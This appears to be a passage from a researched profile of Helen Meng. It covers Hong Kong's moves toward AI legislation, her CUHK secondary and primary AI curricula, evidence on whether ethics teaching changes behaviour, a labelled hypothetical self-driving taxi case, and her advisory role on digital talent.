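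In November 2024 the Legislative Council passed a motion calling on the government to study whether an AI-related legal framework was feasible. In his 2025 Policy Address, the Chief Executive promised a working group under the Department of Justice, and the justice secretary, Paul Lam, convened its steering committee on 6 March 2026. Each bureau first looks for gaps in the laws it is responsible for, and the department coordinates when a problem concerns several bureaus, according to the Hong Kong Government's *SJ convenes Steering Committee meeting on establishment of Inter-Departmental Working Group*.

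Officials moved towards legislation during 2026, though not steadily. In April the Digital Policy Office (2026) was still contrasting its flexible, risk-based approach with "stringent, one-size-fits-all regulation". The same month, Sun said that the government was exploring dedicated AI laws (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong exploring specific AI legislation in legal-framework review*). In June he ruled out an immediate law on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong won't rush embodied AI laws, cites existing rules*). The mainland city of Hangzhou had introduced one in May. Lam suggested that month that legislation might be necessary where people use AI to do harm, as in deepfake fraud, while guidelines or public education could be enough elsewhere (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026).

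The September 2026 Policy Address set out a seven-part strategy for AI risks. According to news.gov.hk's *人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026), vendors selling AI products to the government will have to declare that they meet its requirements, and the Department of Justice has a leading role in addressing crimes committed with AI, the protection of minors, and liability for accidents involving AI products. A coordinating group under the Chief Secretary, the city's second-highest official, has since held its first meeting, as 东方财富网's *香港召开AI风险管治统筹工作组首次会议* (2026) reported in November.

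On 2 December Lam announced that the working group had finished a first review of more than 600 laws and that the government was considering new or amended legislation, according to 东方财富网's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026). The department's three areas mostly concern harm once an AI system is in use, while Meng's list mostly concerns how developers build one. The two overlap on liability. If the lung-cancer software misses a tumour and the patient sues, a court deciding whether the hospital or the developer should pay would want to know what data the developer used and whether it had tested the software on similar patients.

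## Education, talent and advice to the Hong Kong government

At the World Internet Conference workshop in Hong Kong on 14 April 2025, Meng called for training people across disciplines. For example, a judge deciding whether a hospital or a developer should pay for a missed tumour needs help from people who understand both negligence law and how engineers test software. Meng has acted on the idea by developing school curricula and advising the Hong Kong government on digital talent.

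### From education to responsible decisions

According to China Daily's report of the speech, Meng argued that AI governance crosses disciplines and so depends on people with knowledge and skills from more than one. She also argued that students who learn the social, ethical and legal sides of AI, as well as the technical side, will make more comprehensive and responsible decisions in their future work.

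The lung-cancer example shows fairly clearly why several disciplines are needed. A statistician can tell whether 100 South Asian patients are enough for a fair comparison, a lawyer can tell whether the hospital may share their ethnicity, and a radiologist can tell which missed tumours are the most dangerous. A company could hire all three instead of looking for one person who knows all three fields. But an engineer who doesn't know that ethnicity is sensitive data won't think of calling the lawyer, so specialists need at least a little of each other's training.

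The claim about students' later decisions is much less certain. Someone who has studied privacy law will probably notice more privacy problems, but may still ignore them.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment in 2020 that gives the claim some support. They assigned 1,332 university students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity, then checked receipts from campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. So a short ethics lesson can change what people do, at least when the change requires little sacrifice and no manager objects.

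In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill published a less encouraging experiment on software developers. They asked 63 students and 105 professionals how they would act in 11 ethically difficult situations, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The instruction had no observable effect. This is only weak evidence against Meng's view, because a reminder about a code is much less instruction than a course. Neither experiment involved schoolchildren or followed anyone into a job in AI.

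Even a graduate who wants to act ethically may not be free to. An engineer might find that her company's software misses 30% of cancers in South Asian patients, while her manager wants to launch anyway because a competitor is about to. A law requiring companies to test for such differences would strengthen her case and bind the competitor too. Her ethics course can't do that, nor can it compensate a patient or make a company hand over its records. But the people who write that law and inspect the tests need the kind of training Meng recommends.

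Nothing suggests that Meng offers education as a substitute for rules. According to CPII, she told *Ming Pao* in 2023 that Hong Kong could learn from other places in developing regulations. In a sentence quoted by China Daily, she describes learning as necessary but does not claim it is enough: "Only through continuous learning and exploration can we address the challenges".

### The secondary-school curriculum

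Meng's main work on education is the CUHK Jockey Club AI for the Future Project, which began in 2019 with money from the charitable trust of the Hong Kong Jockey Club, the city's horse-racing and betting operator. According to CUHK, she leads it with Yam Yeung, an engineer, and Chai Ching Sing, a specialist in curriculum and instruction. According to an undated biography from Integral Conversation, she has chaired the project's curriculum development since 2019. She may now share that job, because HKEdCity's *Learning & Teaching Expo 2025* (2025) names Savio Wong as co-head of the curriculum team.

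In the first phase, from 2019 to 2021, the team and six secondary schools wrote a teaching pack for Secondary 1 to 3 (roughly ages 12 to 15). The project also developed a robot car for lessons. The government's Education Bureau then adapted the project's material into an AI module, which it offered to all publicly funded secondary schools in 2023.

The bureau recommended 10 to 14 hours of lessons over three years, starting in the 2023–24 school year, according to RTHK's *Ethics matter in junior secondary AI curriculum* (2023). Chen's *Hong Kong rolls out first AI curriculum for junior secondary students* lists the topics as basic AI concepts, computer vision, speech and language, robotic reasoning, ethical issues and AI's effects on society. Pupils would also generate pictures and write letters using mirror sites of ChatGPT.

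If teachers divided the hours equally among the six topics, ethics and social impact together would get only three to five hours over three years. The meat experiment suggests that even an hour or so of discussion can have some effect. But the experiment measured that effect soon afterwards, and a 13-year-old may not start work for another decade.

Published figures for the curriculum's reach measure different things. Six schools helped to write the pack. According to CUHK, staff from more than 80 schools attended a kick-off ceremony, and according to Chen, more than 450 schools received the bureau's memo. CUHK's *AI for the next generation* (2023) says the project had benefited over 10,000 students by June 2023. There is no known figure for how many schools have taught the whole module or how many hours they spent on ethics.

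In *Creation and Evaluation of a Pretertiary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Curriculum*, Chiu, Meng and colleagues (2022) describe how they created the project's curriculum and assessed its efficacy. All three of the project's leaders are among the paper's six authors, so the assessment isn't independent. It also came too early to test Meng's claim about responsible decisions at work. The paper appeared in February 2022, less than three years after the project began, when even the oldest pupils from its first year would have been about 17 or 18.

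The material has since grown. HKEdCity's *Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Junior Secondary Students in Hong Kong* lists the pack as also suitable for Secondary 4 to 6 (up to about age 18) and mentions modules on generative AI. At the 2025 education expo, the project launched a separate generative AI curriculum with self-learning videos.

### Primary schools

Meng told the April 2025 workshop that CUHK had been working with the Education Bureau since 2024 on a standardised curriculum for primary schools, with modules on AI's social impact. China Daily's report is the only known source for this collaboration and doesn't give the number of schools or modules. The project held a panel on AI literacy in primary education at the 2025 expo, which fits her account.

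This curriculum is separate from the bureau's coding lessons for Primary 4 to 6, which come from CoolThink@JC, another project with the same funder (Education Bureau, 2024). The Jockey Club expects its newer scheme, JC GoAI, to reach more than 100,000 students in 300 schools by the 2028–29 school year (Shao, 2026, *HK project to boost innovative learning*). Nothing connects Meng with either project.

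*Digital education blueprint set* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the bureau released a blueprint for digital education in primary and secondary schools, focused on AI education. According to The Standard's *New blueprint to prevent AI over reliance among students* (2026), the blueprint proposes a framework for AI literacy that covers knowledge, skills and ethical values. Ray Cheung, a member of the council that compiled it, said it aimed to standardise teaching that now varies from school to school. A year earlier, Meng had described the primary curriculum as standardised, but no source shows that her project's work shaped the blueprint.

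### The self-driving car exercise

One primary module uses practical scenarios, such as ethical decision-making in self-driving cars, to teach pupils about privacy and liability. China Daily gives no more detail, so the following case is invented.

A self-driving taxi in Kowloon brakes too late at a crossing and breaks a boy's arm. Two weeks earlier the manufacturer had released an update that helps the car notice children stepping out from behind parked vans, but the taxi company hadn't installed it. The passenger was asleep.

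Most pupils would probably blame the taxi company, which could have prevented the accident in a few minutes. Different facts might change their minds. If the manufacturer knew about the fault for a year before releasing the update, it deserves much of the blame. If the car had told the passenger to watch the road and be ready to brake, falling asleep matters, although pupils might ask whether anyone can stay alert for an hour while doing nothing. In each case, pupils have to work out which people could have prevented the injury and which of them had a duty to, and they can do this without deciding whether the car itself did something wrong.

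To prove any of this, the boy's family needs the car's video and software records. The video also shows everyone at a nearby bus stop, and a microphone inside the car may have recorded the passenger's phone call before he fell asleep. The taxi company could protect these people's privacy by deleting all recordings every night, but that would destroy the family's evidence. If it keeps everything for a year, it has a detailed record of who was where in Kowloon. A sensible compromise might be to keep only the minute around a collision and blur bystanders' faces.

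The exercise suits this age group because it shows that privacy and liability can conflict, and pupils don't need to know programming to see why. But the taxi company holds the recordings, and it has a reason to delete them if they show that it was at fault. Even if pupils agree on a perfect compromise, the family will still need a law that makes the company keep the recordings and hand them over.

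### Talks and panels since 2024

Meng has given a talk called "Building a Responsible AI Future: Ethics, Safety, and Governance in Education and Research" at least twice. She gave it at the Hong Kong International Computer Conference on 5 November 2024, in a 25-minute slot according to the programme, Hong Kong Computer Society's *Hong Kong International Computer Conference 2024* (2024). She also gave it in Shenzhen, at a conference on AI and creativity that drew more than 1,000 people. No abstract, slides or recording of either talk is known.

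The title resembles the other sentence China Daily quotes from the speech she gave five months after the Hong Kong talk: "Education and research are very important in AI governance." She may have made much the same argument in November, but a shared phrase is weak evidence of that.

Later that afternoon she moderated a 45-minute panel called "The Upsides and Undersides of AI". The panellists were a lawyer from the privacy commissioner's office (PCPD), an official from the government's Digital Policy Office, a computer scientist from CUHK and Yi Zeng, the AI ethics scholar whose lecture she had moderated the month before. CUHK says Meng organised the panel. If that means she chose the guests, the mix of government and academic speakers fits her view that governance crosses disciplines. The only known account of the discussion, the PCPD's *Promoting AI Security* (2024), says that the office's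 lawyer spoke about the promises and perils of AI, but doesn't report anything Meng said.

Zeng was also on a panel about technical approaches to responsible AI that Meng moderated at a CUHK conference in December 2025, for which CUHK published a programme. Her only recorded remark as a moderator is from the June 2024 discussion at the Asia Society, which she ended by stressing trust, according to Hang Lung Mathematics Awards.

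Her interview with the Hong Kong Federation of Youth Groups, "Getting Ahead of the Curve", appeared in *Learning Reimagined*, the June 2024 issue of the federation's quarterly, Youth Hong Kong. According to CUHK's one-sentence summary, she discussed how AI can drive innovation and improve learning. She may also have discussed risks or rules, which the summary doesn't mention.

### Advice on digital talent

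In July 2022 the Hong Kong government appointed Meng to the Digital Economy Development Committee, and she became convenor of its sub-group on talent. The Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, chairs the committee, and its other members are six officials and thirteen people from outside the government, according to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Digital Economy Development Committee*. Integral Conversation says she has held other government appointments but doesn't name them.

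The Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau gives the sub-group four tasks:

- develop strategies and measures for producing the talent a digital economy needs
- identify the core technology skills and types of talent required
- identify ways of cultivating talent
- find ways to recruit and retain people from Hong Kong, the mainland and overseas

These tasks do not include ethics or regulation. The post made Meng an adviser on the supply of skilled workers, so it is not evidence that she advised the government on AI rules.

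Besides Meng, her sub-group had six official members and nine others. They included Duncan Chiu, the lawmaker who wanted Hong Kong to build up expertise before it legislated on AI, and Harry Shum, a guest at the June 2024 discussion she moderated. With so many members, any conclusion was probably a compromise, and no known separate statement by Meng shows where she disagreed.

The whole committee made 12 core recommendations under five headings. Human Resources Online's *Digital Policy Office set to be up by mid-year* (2024) describes the talent plan as better training to cultivate and retain people in Hong Kong, and efforts to attract others from outside. This closely follows the sub-group's instructions to find ways to do both, so it is little evidence of what Meng herself thought the city should do. She gave a talk in 2023 on generative AI, the future of work and talent cultivation, listed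 in a CUHK conference programme (2023), but only its title is known.

The DEDC can only advise, as Chan says in *HK has multi-pronged digital strategy* (2024). In practice, its advice is harder to separate from government decisions than that of most advisory bodies, because Chan chairs the committee and also writes the Budget that funds much of what it recommends. Still, the government, not the committee, decided to set up the Digital Policy Office in 2024, after receiving the committee's recommendations. Meng's membership doesn't make her responsible for that decision or any other that followed.

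It isn't clear how active the DEDC still is. An undated page on the bureau's website lists its members, including Meng. The page uses the title "Commissioner for Digital Policy", which was introduced with the new office, so someone has edited it since mid-2024. There is no known announcement that the committee has ended, but other bodies now cover some of its area of work. The 2024 Policy Address created a Committee on Education, Technology and Talents under the Chief Secretary to coordinate work across bureaus, according to the Legislative Council's *Empowering Hong Kong by nurturing and pooling talents* (2026).

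Chan also chairs the newer Committee on AI+ and Industry Development Strategy, which he announced in the 2026–27 Budget. It first met on 29 June 2026 and discussed talent, governance, research and investment. The Hong Kong Government's *Committee on AI+ and Industry Development Strategy holds first meeting* lists 15 non-official members, and Meng isn't among them. Eight more people sit on the committee because they chair particular public bodies, none of which Meng is known to chair. Her absence may reflect the committee's purpose of getting industries to use AI. Li reported in *Chan* (2026) that the committee planned to start with health technology and embodied AI.

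The government is spending HK$50 million on AI training for the public, with more than 200 events and an estimated 50,000 participants over two years. *Driving Innovation in Hong Kong's Digital Economy* (Ng, 2026), a set of government slides, appears to outline the same programme. The slides mention "a culture of responsible AI use" for students, parents, the elderly and disadvantaged groups, but only practical skills and employability for university students, young researchers and professionals. The slides are brief, so courses for the second group may well cover ethics too. On Meng's argument they should, because these people will decide how to build AI systems and where to use them.
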